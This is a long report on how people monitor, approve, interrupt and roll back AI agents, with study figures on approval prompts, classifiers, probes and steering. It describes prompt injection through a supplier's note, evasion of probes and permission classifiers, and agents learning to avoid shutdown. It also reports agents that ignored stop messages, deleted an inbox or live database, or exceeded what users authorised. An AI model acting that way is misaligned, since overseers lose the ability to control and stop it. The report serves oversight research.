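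*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) covers 53 traits, including 17 for clinical settings, 8 for elementary education and 9 for agents. A longer list is less likely to miss something important, but it would crowd a sunburst chart. Karny and colleagues limited their chart to six traits to avoid overwhelming people. A designer could instead choose traits to suit the task, or show a reading only when it becomes unusual.

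A single direction is also a simplified picture of what happens inside the model. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes trait vectors as useful summaries that don't fully explain the mechanism. A supervisor can see from a falling empathy score that something has changed, but not whether the cause was the topic, the user's tone or an instruction hidden in a web page.

### Side effects of steering

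Bajwa and Poesio also tested whether their vectors could control the model. In one test, they steered the model while it read a transcript, and asked it whether the assistant in the transcript had been deceptive. In another, the steered model wrote its own reply, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated from 1 to 10 how strongly the reply showed the trait.

Steering often changed the model's judgement of the transcript more than its behaviour. On real conversations, the strongest steering for high-stakes awareness shifted the yes-or-no judgement by more than the normal gap between low-stakes and high-stakes examples, but the rating of the model's own replies rose only from 1.67 to 2.38. Deception ratings barely changed on unfamiliar examples.

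The tests could give opposite results. At one setting for sycophancy, the model's judgement of a transcript moved away from "sycophantic" while the sycophancy rating of its own replies rose from about 1 to more than 9. Those replies were also much less coherent. A designer who tested the control only by having the model judge transcripts would have concluded that it worked backwards. Each rating averaged only 24 replies, and the researchers did not check the automatic ratings against human ones. They tested only whether steering could add a behaviour. A supervisor would more often want to remove one, which may be easier or harder.

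The effect of steering depends heavily on its strength. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B. As they increased the strength, the intended trait typically grew, peaked and then declined, while the answers became steadily less coherent and less relevant. Steered answers scored 44 out of 100 for relevance on average, compared with about 80 when the researchers instead asked the model to adopt the behaviour. The average of 44 covers all their trials, so it probably includes stronger steering than a sensible designer would allow.

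Steering also worked better for some behaviours than others. For personality traits, it matched or slightly beat written instructions, scoring 90.8 compared with 87.9 for instructions on the same model. For imitating public figures such as Marie Curie, it scored 51.4, compared with 89.1 for instructions. Adding a direction can make a model more agreeable, but it seems unable to supply the detailed knowledge needed for a convincing impression.

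Moving several sliders at once often makes their vectors interfere with one another, according to *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026), which proposes applying the vectors in a sequence that adjusts for this. Some traits are also easier to move in one direction than the other. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that a model resisted becoming self-interested even under strong steering, probably because of its safety training. Bas and Novak, by contrast, found sycophancy and power-seeking among the easiest behaviours to increase. A slider that works in one model may therefore do little in another.

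### Sliders in the hands of users

*DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) tested steering with people revising text. The system generates 30 versions of a draft, finds the main ways the activations differ between versions, and has a language model name each one. The user sees each one as a slider with a label such as "Formality" or "Urgency" and sample text from each end. Moving a slider steers the model as it writes a new version, and another view marks the changes.

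Sixteen people revised five texts with the sliders and five by typing instructions to the same model. They took an average of 3.22 minutes per text with the sliders and 5.72 minutes when typing, and their median ratings for mental demand were 2 and 5 out of 7. They felt equally successful with both methods. Fifteen said they would not have thought to request the same changes in writing, so the sliders seem to have given people ideas for changes as well as a way to make them.

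The participants mostly agreed that the labels described the changes accurately. They were less sure that the sliders changed only what the labels described; the median rating was 4.5, not reliably different from the neutral midpoint of 4. Side effects matter little when a writer can see the whole text and undo a change, but they would matter more if someone used a "caution" slider on an agent and couldn't see that it had also become worse at reading calendars.

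A control can also act automatically when a reading leaves its normal range. Lu and colleagues call their version activation capping. If h is the current list of activations, v is the assistant axis with a length of 1, and τ is the lowest score allowed, the system replaces h with:

h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Suppose τ is 2. If the score is 3, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the score is 1.2, the minimum is −0.8, so the system adds 0.8 times v to bring the score back up to 2. This method should do less damage than pushing the model at every step because it leaves normal activations alone.

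The researchers tested capping with prompts that tell a model to play a character willing to help with something harmful. The rate of harmful responses fell by nearly 60 per cent, with no overall loss on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. They chose the settings that worked best on these tests, so the benefit may be somewhat smaller elsewhere. Capping works even if no supervisor notices the reading, but it doesn't let the supervisor decide what counts as normal.

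### Activation readings in products

The clearest commercial use of activation readings is in safeguards that run in the background. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind has deployed probes in versions of Gemini that the public uses, to detect people trying to use the model for cyberattacks. These probes help the company monitor its users, unlike TalkTuner, which was meant to help users monitor the model.

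Google DeepMind's experience still suggests what a public display would require. Cost should not be a serious obstacle, because the model has already computed the activations. Kramár and colleagues' best probes matched the accuracy of separate language-model monitors at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Making the probes reliable was harder. Those trained on short inputs did badly on long ones, partly because averaging over thousands of tokens can dilute a brief sign of trouble. Probes designed to detect the strongest signal within the input did better. The probes remained vulnerable to prompts adapted to evade them. When a probe was uncertain, passing the input to a language model improved accuracy, and this was needed for only about 8 per cent of inputs. A display for users could similarly mark uncertain readings.

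People can see some readings for themselves on Neuronpedia, a public platform aimed mainly at researchers. According to Karny and colleagues, it includes an interactive demonstration of the assistant axis. A chat product that showed ordinary users several traits while they worked on a task would go well beyond this.

Access to the activations is a practical barrier. To get them, Karny and colleagues had to run an open-weight model themselves. A developer whose product relies on another company's closed model can build such a display only if that company supplies the activations or the finished readings. Gauges also need maintenance, because a probe for one model may not work on its replacement. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* studied four models that each had at least two successors within months. As its title indicates, probes can sometimes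 carry over, which would save developers from collecting labelled examples and retraining after every update.

Users would also have to trust whoever runs the display. Karny and colleagues warn that a company could make its chatbot look safer by lowering the displayed sycophancy score. Outsiders can repeat the calculation for an open-weight model and compare the results, but for a closed model they would need access to the activations.

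## Asking for approval before each action

An approval prompt makes the agent wait for the supervisor, whereas a display helps only if the supervisor looks at it in time. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found approval prompts in 15 of the 21 agent products they examined.

In Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, the model proposes an action, often a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer's operating system). Ordinary software checks the proposal against a list of rules before anything runs. A deny rule blocks the action, an allow rule lets it through and an ask rule pauses the run. If no rule applies, the outcome depends on the mode the user has chosen. In Manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the agent can read the project's files freely but has to ask before most edits, shell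 commands and network connections. The user sees the command and allows or refuses it. A "don't ask again" option lets similar commands run later without a pause.

### What the prompt leaves out

The text of a command can reveal very little about its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. The paper finds that user review was a factor in 105 of 290 incident reports. In 80, users had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative.

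People can just as easily miss how far an action's effects reach. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a software project. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, wrote a pattern to match their names and issued a command to delete them. Someone asked to approve that command would not be able to tell from it how many branches matched or whether colleagues still needed them.

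An action can look safe when earlier steps have made it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called "report.csv". The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the filename is unremarkable, so a careful person who sees only this request for approval would probably grant it.

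### How often people refuse

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93 per cent the company reported in March. The rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent of commands if only one in 100 deserved refusal.

By contrast, users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents. The two rates measure different things, because a user rejects a plan by choosing "No, keep planning" and then saying what to change. Many rejections are therefore probably requests for a better plan. The higher rate suggests that users read plans more closely, but it doesn't show that they would spot a dangerous step in a plan.

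Many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

Programmers describe similar habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent that they skim them and 20.6 per cent that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 76.6 per cent said they take more care with requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which are riskier.

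### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study, and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because the underlying action stayed the same. Anthropic also tested the dangerous commands on a classifier, a model that decides whether to block an action.

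The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6 per cent) and the classifier blocked 937 (89 per cent). The published figures imply this breakdown:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

On average, people stopped 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89 per cent. People's rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

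This is strong evidence that an approval prompt can fail badly even when the person has unlimited time to answer. The exact rates are less certain, partly because Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to explain why it was replacing prompts with the classifier. The testers were also not working on their own code, so a bad command would not have harmed them, and a programmer with a real customer database might read more carefully. The stakes were the same throughout, so they wouldn't easily explain the fall from 17 to 5 per cent. But part of the fall could have occurred because people who click quickly were more likely to reach the fiftieth prompt.

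Clearly dangerous commands are also the easiest kind for a classifier to catch. In March 2026, Anthropic tested an earlier version of the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. It missed about nine of them (17 per cent). In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly counted the action as one the user had approved. For example, when a user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

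*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the system on harder cases, in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or level of risk was not. The system missed 81 per cent of the actions that went too far, partly because the agent could achieve the same effect by editing project files, which the classifier doesn't check. Among the actions it did check, the classifier missed 70.3 per cent of those that went too far and blocked 31.9 per cent of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their result and the 17 per cent to the different workload. They did not test people on the same cases, so the study doesn't show whether a person would do better.

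Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. It used a model to look for serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found such harm in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those using the classifier. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The rates also depend on how many sessions were flagged in each mode. Suppose, with invented figures, that each mode had six seriously harmful sessions, but the safety systems flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 automatic ones. The rates would be 6.3 and 2.4 per cent even though the amount of harm was the same. The comparison is therefore much weaker evidence than the experiment.

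Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice is consistent with its results, because the experiment measured how people behave after a series of routine prompts, and someone who sets out to check one important change may do much better.

### Why people stop checking

Psychologists have studied failures of sustained attention since Norman Mackworth's experiments in 1948, in which people watched for brief, occasional signals. In one test, the signal was a double step by a pointer that moved like a clock hand. According to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review, people missed more signals after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove this decline, but urging people to pay special attention had no effect.

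The decline in the Claude Code study looks similar, although a permission prompt waits for an answer and a double step is over in a moment. Signal detection theory helps to separate the possible causes. It distinguishes a person's sensitivity, their ability to tell dangerous commands from safe ones, from their criterion, the amount of evidence they need before they refuse. Sensitivity is:

d′ = z(share of dangerous commands refused) − z(share of safe commands refused)

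The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal distribution, measured in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.05) is about −1.64. Suppose the testers refused 3 per cent of safe commands early in a session, a figure chosen only for illustration. If they also refused 17 per cent of dangerous commands, d′ would be −0.95 − (−1.88) = 0.93. If they later refused 5 per cent of dangerous commands and still refused 3 per cent of safe ones, d′ would fall to 0.24, and they would have largely lost the ability to tell the two apart. But if their refusals of safe commands had fallen to 0.5 per cent, d′ would still be 0.93. They would have become more reluctant to refuse any command, but no worse at telling dangerous commands from safe ones.

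Anthropic's article doesn't report how often people refused safe commands in the experiment, so either explanation is possible. The review offers a third explanation, that people stop paying attention to the source of the signals for a while. Someone who clicks "yes" without reading would approve safe and dangerous commands alike.

People are probably also worse at catching bad requests when those requests are rare. The review describes a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun in which people looked for a slightly larger disk in a row of six. The target appeared in between 2 and 36 per cent of trials. When it was more common, people were more likely to spot it but raised more false alarms. Other studies of approval prompts fit this pattern. Half the requests in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues were unsafe, and people shown an ordinary prompt refused 45 per cent of the unsafe ones.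 In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 7 of 18 actions went beyond the task, and people who had to approve every action refused about 60 per cent of those seven. The tasks and prompts differed in other ways, so this is only suggestive. But an experiment in which a third or half of the requests are bad probably makes people look more vigilant than they are at work.

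A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion without checking it against other information. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found it in both experts and novices, and in both teams and individuals. It leads people to act on bad advice and to miss problems the system doesn't point out. Training and instructions did not prevent it. Parasuraman and Manzey also found that complacency, or poor monitoring of automation, arises when other tasks compete for the person's attention, and that simple practice doesn't overcome it.

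Approving an agent's actions creates these conditions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that the user has to pursue their own goal while judging whether each step is accurate and safe, and what it might lead to. When the programmer wants the feature finished and the agent's last 50 steps were fine, approving the next one without much thought nearly always saves time.

### Asking less often

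An obvious remedy is to ask only about the actions that matter. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of a reviewer who gets tired to show that asking more often can make a system less safe. As an invented example, suppose an agent takes 500 actions, five of them dangerous. If the system asks about all 500 and the person catches 5 per cent of the dangerous ones, they stop 0.25 on average. If a filter passes on only 20 actions, including four of the dangerous ones, the person can pay closer attention. If they catch half of those four, they stop two, even though the filter missed one.

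The benefit depends on people paying more attention when there are fewer prompts, which didn't happen in Yan's experiment. In it, 113 people, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and participants decided on the other ten, including all seven that went beyond the task. A third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories (spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and private data).

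The first group blocked 59.6 per cent of the overreaching actions and the second 53.9 per cent, so cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 did not visibly improve the result. Sessions lasted only about 11 minutes, so people may not have had time to grow tired. A filter could still help someone who faces hundreds of prompts a day.

The third group did worst, blocking about 40 per cent. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. When prompted, they then approved 67 per cent of the overreaching actions, compared with 40 per cent in the first group. Yan assigned some later recruits only to the third group, so the groups were not fully randomised. Some of the approvals may also have been reasonable. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, for example, which few people would mind. Even so, the result shows that writing one's own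 rules doesn't guarantee better protection. People in all three groups reported a high degree of control, including those who had allowed the most overreaching actions.

Designers can also limit what an action can affect, so that fewer actions need approval. For example, they can run an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps it from reaching the rest of the computer or the network. Three of the people Salerno and colleagues interviewed said they pay less attention to prompts when the agent is in a controlled environment, which is sensible if the boundaries are right. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database, which Wang and colleagues attribute to boundaries that were too wide. They also warn that each click on "always allow" widens an agent's permissions, and that no product they studied has a systematic way to narrow them again.

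### Asking about something easier to judge

A plan gives the person one larger decision instead of dozens of small ones, and it describes the work in terms of the goal. The 39 per cent rejection rate suggests that people use the opportunity to reject plans. But reviewing a plan does not make them good at finding its flaws, since participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* trusted nearly every plan, including the faulty ones. Approving a plan at the start also doesn't let people catch later departures from it. In the invoice example, the step "Send the totals to the auditor" would have been reasonable to approve.

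*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions other alternatives to a yes-or-no prompt, such as flagging irreversible actions and having agents report when they are uncertain. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand an action back so that the person can change its details before it runs. This would suit the ticket buyer, who wants the agent to book tickets, but for Saturday. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users say whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach, since otherwise an agent may try a different command to do the same thing.

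Hossain and colleagues tested whether a more informative prompt led to better decisions. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays. The first gave a short description of the action. The second added exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of earlier events. The fourth reorganised the same information around the consequence of the action. In the invoice case, it showed that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that the proposed action would send it to the auditor. The volunteer still had to decide whether this broke the instructions.

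| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, instructions and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same information, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from reorganising it was uncertain. After adjustment, unsafe approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower with the reorganised information, with a 95 per cent interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the danger depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the log or the consequence display. The researchers made sure the consequence statements in this experiment were correct, but in a separate test their automatic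 monitor detected 89.2 per cent of violations, so a real prompt would sometimes omit the crucial fact.

The better prompts also took people about twice as long and felt considerably more demanding. Some designers might welcome that and force people to reflect, for example by keeping the "allow" button inactive for ten seconds or requiring the user to type what the command will do. The experiment supports this idea only indirectly, because the people who took longer also had more to read. Someone who looked at "python3 setup.py" for ten more seconds still wouldn't learn what the script does. Forcing a pause on every prompt would also make long sessions more tiring, so pauses would be best kept for a few serious and irreversible actions.

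Short breaks might also help. In a 1958 vigilance experiment, interrupting the task for 30 seconds every five minutes markedly reduced the decline in detection. Feedback also helped in Mackworth's experiments. A company could provide it by occasionally inserting a harmless command that looks dangerous and telling users if they approved it. These tests would also make apparently dangerous commands less rare, but they might annoy people or teach them to treat a real danger as another test.

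### When a classifier gives the approval

Anthropic's main remedy is to take most of these decisions away from the user. Its auto mode uses the classifier described above, and by late 2026 this mode was the default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan. The user's own rules still apply first, except for very broad allow rules, which auto mode sets aside. Reading and most edits within the project go ahead without review. The classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands and network requests.

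Claude Code sends the classifier the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. According to Anthropic, this prevents the agent from talking the classifier into a bad decision and makes the classifier harder to influence through instructions hidden in a web page. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries another approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

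The user now mostly exercises control in advance. They choose the mode, write rules and describe the task, and the classifier treats their words as the limit of what they have authorised. A user who writes "don't push" can stop the agent from uploading changes that it could normally upload. But Anthropic warns that this restriction can disappear if the software shortens a long conversation and drops the message. Only a deny rule guarantees the restriction. Users can also see recently blocked actions and approve one for another attempt. If the classifier wrongly allows an action, the user gets no such notice, and the action looks like any other line in the trace.

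Wang and colleagues argue that human participation can't be replaced, because the person is the only source of information about what they want. A request such as "fix this bug" leaves out a lot, and even a perfect model couldn't recover facts the user never provided. They add that an attacker who can manipulate the agent may also be able to manipulate the model that checks it. As evidence, they noted in April 2026 that every product they studied kept people involved in security decisions and that none relied on a model to infer what the user intended. That evidence is weaker now that a leading coding agent uses a classifier by default. The argument about missing information still holds, but a user who approves a command without reading it doesn't provide any information either.

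The classifier and the human reviewer make different kinds of mistakes. Requiring the tester's approval as well as the classifier's would have stopped only 6 more of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands. On real cases, the classifier typically erred by misreading what the user had consented to, and the user is the best person to ask whether "Clean up the PR" included overwriting the history. A sensible division would therefore let the classifier block obvious dangers and send the user a few questions about what they meant. Claude Code partly allows this, since users can add ask rules that prompt them before particular commands even in auto mode. But auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, so the user may never learn that their request was ambiguous.

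## Interrupting and stopping a running system

A supervisor who lets a classifier or a standing rule approve an agent's actions can still interrupt the work. However, the agent may keep affecting the world for some time after the supervisor presses "Stop".

Suppose the ticket buyer's agent is running on a computer at home. The buyer, on a train, sees on a phone that the agent has chosen Sunday, and types "stop". The message has to reach the program that carries out the agent's actions, and that program has to check for it. If the program checks for messages only at the end of the task, the buyer's message waits until then. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) proposes checking after every event in the agent's work, so that the wait lasts no longer than one action or one call to the model.

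Even a program that stops promptly can't take back an action already under way. If the agent has already sent the payment request, the museum's server may complete the sale after the agent stops. The interrupt also leaves the task unfinished, perhaps with one ticket in the basket and a half-completed form. The buyer can then let the agent resume, finish by hand, or roll back to an earlier state.

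### Stop messages and enforced stops

A typed "stop" often becomes part of the text that the model reads, so the work ends only if the model responds by ending it. *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that such an instruction, however firm, is only one more consideration for the model to weigh. A person can instead close the program that carries out the model's actions. The model can act only through that program, so closing it ends the actions whatever the model writes. Revoking the agent's access to an account or cutting its network connection can work in the same way.

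An enforced stop halts only the parts of a system it controls, so Gemini Spark can continue a task after the user has stopped its browsing. It can also be cruder than a message asking the agent to stop, because a cooperative agent could finish saving a file first, whereas cutting the power might damage the file.

### Summer Yue's email agent

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta, lost control of an AI agent that was sorting her email. The agent, OpenClaw, was running on a Mac mini. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026), an article in Fortune, reports that she had tried the same workflow on a test inbox for weeks without trouble.

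Yue then asked the agent to look through her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. According to her explanation of what went wrong, reproduced by Willison (2026), the inbox was so large that the software compacted the conversation, replacing it with a shorter version that left out her instruction to wait. The test inbox had been too small to reveal this problem. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists the loss of users' constraints among the ways agent software can fail.

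Yue's screenshots show her asking at 6:00 pm what the agent was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". It kept issuing commands, including one meant to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes a later message in which she told the agent that it had stopped only when she killed all the processes on that computer. Goldman reports that the agent deleted her entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that it attempted to delete emails.

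It is unclear from these accounts why the messages failed. They may have waited in a queue while the agent worked, or the model may have received them and carried on. Checking for messages more often would have solved only the first problem, while a stop button on the phone that closed the program directly would have solved both.

### Stopping distance

A car travels some way while its driver reacts and the brakes take effect. An agent similarly keeps acting after its first mistake:

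further actions = actions per second × (seconds to notice and press stop + seconds of delay)

Suppose an agent takes two actions a second, its supervisor needs eight seconds to notice a mistake and press the stop button, and the signal takes another second to work. The agent takes 2 × (8 + 1) = 18 further actions before it stops. A button that worked instantly would prevent only two, because the other 16 happen before the supervisor presses it. An agent that acted once every five seconds, roughly the pace of events in Magentic-UI, would take about two further actions.

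The harm depends on what those actions do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through the company's public service for developers were irreversible. If each of the 18 actions independently had that chance of being irreversible, the probability of at least one irreversible action would be 1 − 0.992¹⁸, or about 13 per cent. An instant button would lower this to 12 per cent, while keeping the slow button but halving the share of irreversible actions would lower it to 7 per cent.

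In practice the actions are unlikely to be independent, because an agent that has misunderstood its task tends to repeat the same kind of mistake. Eighteen permanent deletions are much worse than eighteen wrong edits to a document with a full version history, because the edits can be undone. A single command can also delete thousands of emails before any supervisor could react.

### What a supervisor can undo

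Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes according to what can be done about them afterwards. The examples here are adapted to the museum trip:

| Class | Example | Remedy after a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | Reading the price list | None needed |
| Reversible | Adding a calendar entry | Delete the entry |
| Compensable | Booking tickets that carry a cancellation fee | Cancel and pay the fee |
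| Irreversible | Deleting the only copy of a file | None |

They conclude that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". Even a better model can't unsend an email, so reducing such problems means changing the tools or delaying the irreversible steps. The conclusion follows almost directly from how they define the classes, but it is a useful rule for designers.

To handle a change of mind, their method first finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request. Suppose the agent compares prices, books Sunday tickets, adds the visit to a calendar and emails a friend, and the buyer then asks for Saturday. The booking is the earliest conflict, so the agent keeps the price comparison, cancels the booking, deletes the calendar entry, sends the friend a correction and continues from there. In simulated tasks, this produced results about as good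 as starting again and wasted less than a tenth as many completed steps. The researchers had labelled every tool with its class in advance, which a real agent's developer would also have to do.

Those labels are hard to get right. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Whoever undoes the change must have a full record of that state, they must have the authority to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. Deleting a public post fails the last condition if anyone has read it.

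Waghmare and Sufi's draft ratings put 115 of 536 tools (21.5 per cent) in the least reversible of five classes. This is compatible with Anthropic's figure of 0.8 per cent, because agents may seldom use the riskiest tools they have. The ratings are uncertain. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with help from an AI system, only 75 matched the draft, and the review put 67 of the others in a less reversible class than the draft had.

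Restoring an old copy can do damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a saved file removed the agent's edit but also erased work that someone else had added since. Merging the versions kept both people's work when the changes were in separate paragraphs. When the changes overlapped, the merge left the conflict for someone to resolve.

### When rollback goes wrong

Software can easily delete the last few turns of an agent's conversation, but this doesn't undo what the agent did in those turns. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives the examples of changed files and sent requests. Deleting the turns may not even remove their effect on the model. The paper cites an audit in which the server running the model kept stored calculations from an abandoned attempt, and these changed a decision in 25 of 63 cases.

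An agent that returns to an earlier point may also repeat what it did before. *ACRFence* (2026) describes an attack in which an agent transfers money and then asks the recipient's service to confirm receipt. The service sends a faulty reply that crashes the agent. The software restores the agent to a point before the transfer, so the agent pays again. Because the model generates a new reference number, the bank treats this as a separate payment. None of the 12 agent frameworks in the paper's survey guaranteed that an action would happen only once.

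Some newer systems can undo more of what an agent has done. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and its working environment together, and keeps information from the failed attempt for the next one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes Planarian, which saves local files and records a compensating action for each remote change. Remote changes can be undone only if such an action exists and succeeds. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running for long periods, found that rollback was the rarest capability it examined, and that undoing outside effects such as payments was rarer still.

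Delaying outside actions may be simpler than undoing them. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that holding these actions in a buffer for checking reduced irreversible mistakes. If the buffer held each action for ten seconds, the supervisor in the stopping-distance example could cancel the original mistake and all 18 further actions before any took effect. However, the agent would have to wait whenever its next step depended on the result of a delayed action.

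### Redirecting an agent

Supervisors often want to change a task rather than end it. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested how six models handle such changes on 165 web tasks. Partway through each task, a simulated user added a requirement, corrected a mistake in the request or withdrew a detail.

Claude Opus 4.5 did best, completing 91 of the tasks (55 per cent) when the user added a requirement, compared with 22 when it never received the addition. The other models completed between 23 and 44 per cent. Most of the successes came within about ten actions of the message, so a supervisor who sees no sign of the change by then has good reason to step in again. The models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. The interruptions were also fairly gentle, since they supplied missing information and didn't require the agent to undo anything.

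### How often people interrupt

Anthropic's usage study has the best data on interrupts in real work. It covers Claude Code from late 2025 to early 2026, when the tool still asked before each action by default. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Users with around 10 sessions of experience interrupted 5 per cent of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9 per cent. The share of sessions in which users approved everything automatically also rose with experience, from about 20 per cent to over 40 per cent.

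Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action beforehand, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company sees the rise in interrupts as a sign of "active monitoring".

The reasons for interrupting partly support this. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions, and the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent). In another 17 per cent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some interruptions had little to do with errors. In 7 per cent the user already had enough help to continue alone, in another 7 per cent they wanted to do the next step themselves, and in 5 per cent they had changed their requirements.

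Interruption figures don't show how many errors people missed. Suppose experienced users interrupt 9 turns in 100, and about 3 of those interruptions correct the agent. If only 3 of the 100 turns contained a serious error, the users may have caught them all. If 12 did, they missed at least 9.

The rise has other possible explanations. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. People who no longer see approval prompts also have to interrupt to make corrections they could once have made by refusing an action. And the published rates are averages for users with similar experience, so they don't show whether the people who turned off approval are the same ones who interrupt. In a later Anthropic experiment, testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, which is a reason for caution about how much experienced users notice, although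 the experiment tested prompts and not interrupts.

A low interrupt rate isn't necessarily bad, because better agents need fewer corrections. Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period.

Agents can also stop themselves. On complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops). It also stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13 per cent) and to get approval (11 per cent). These questions help with mistakes that the supervisor would struggle to see, such as a wrong assumption about what the supervisor wants, but only if the model detects its own uncertainty.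 Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

When people use Claude through other companies' products, they are less involved in harder work. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones. Claude judged this from the records and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so a good way to interrupt matters more on long tasks.

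### Why a system might avoid being stopped

An off switch is easy to install, but *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes the real challenge as training an agent that doesn't learn to avoid being switched off. A reinforcement learning agent can learn to avoid interruptions that reduce its rewards.

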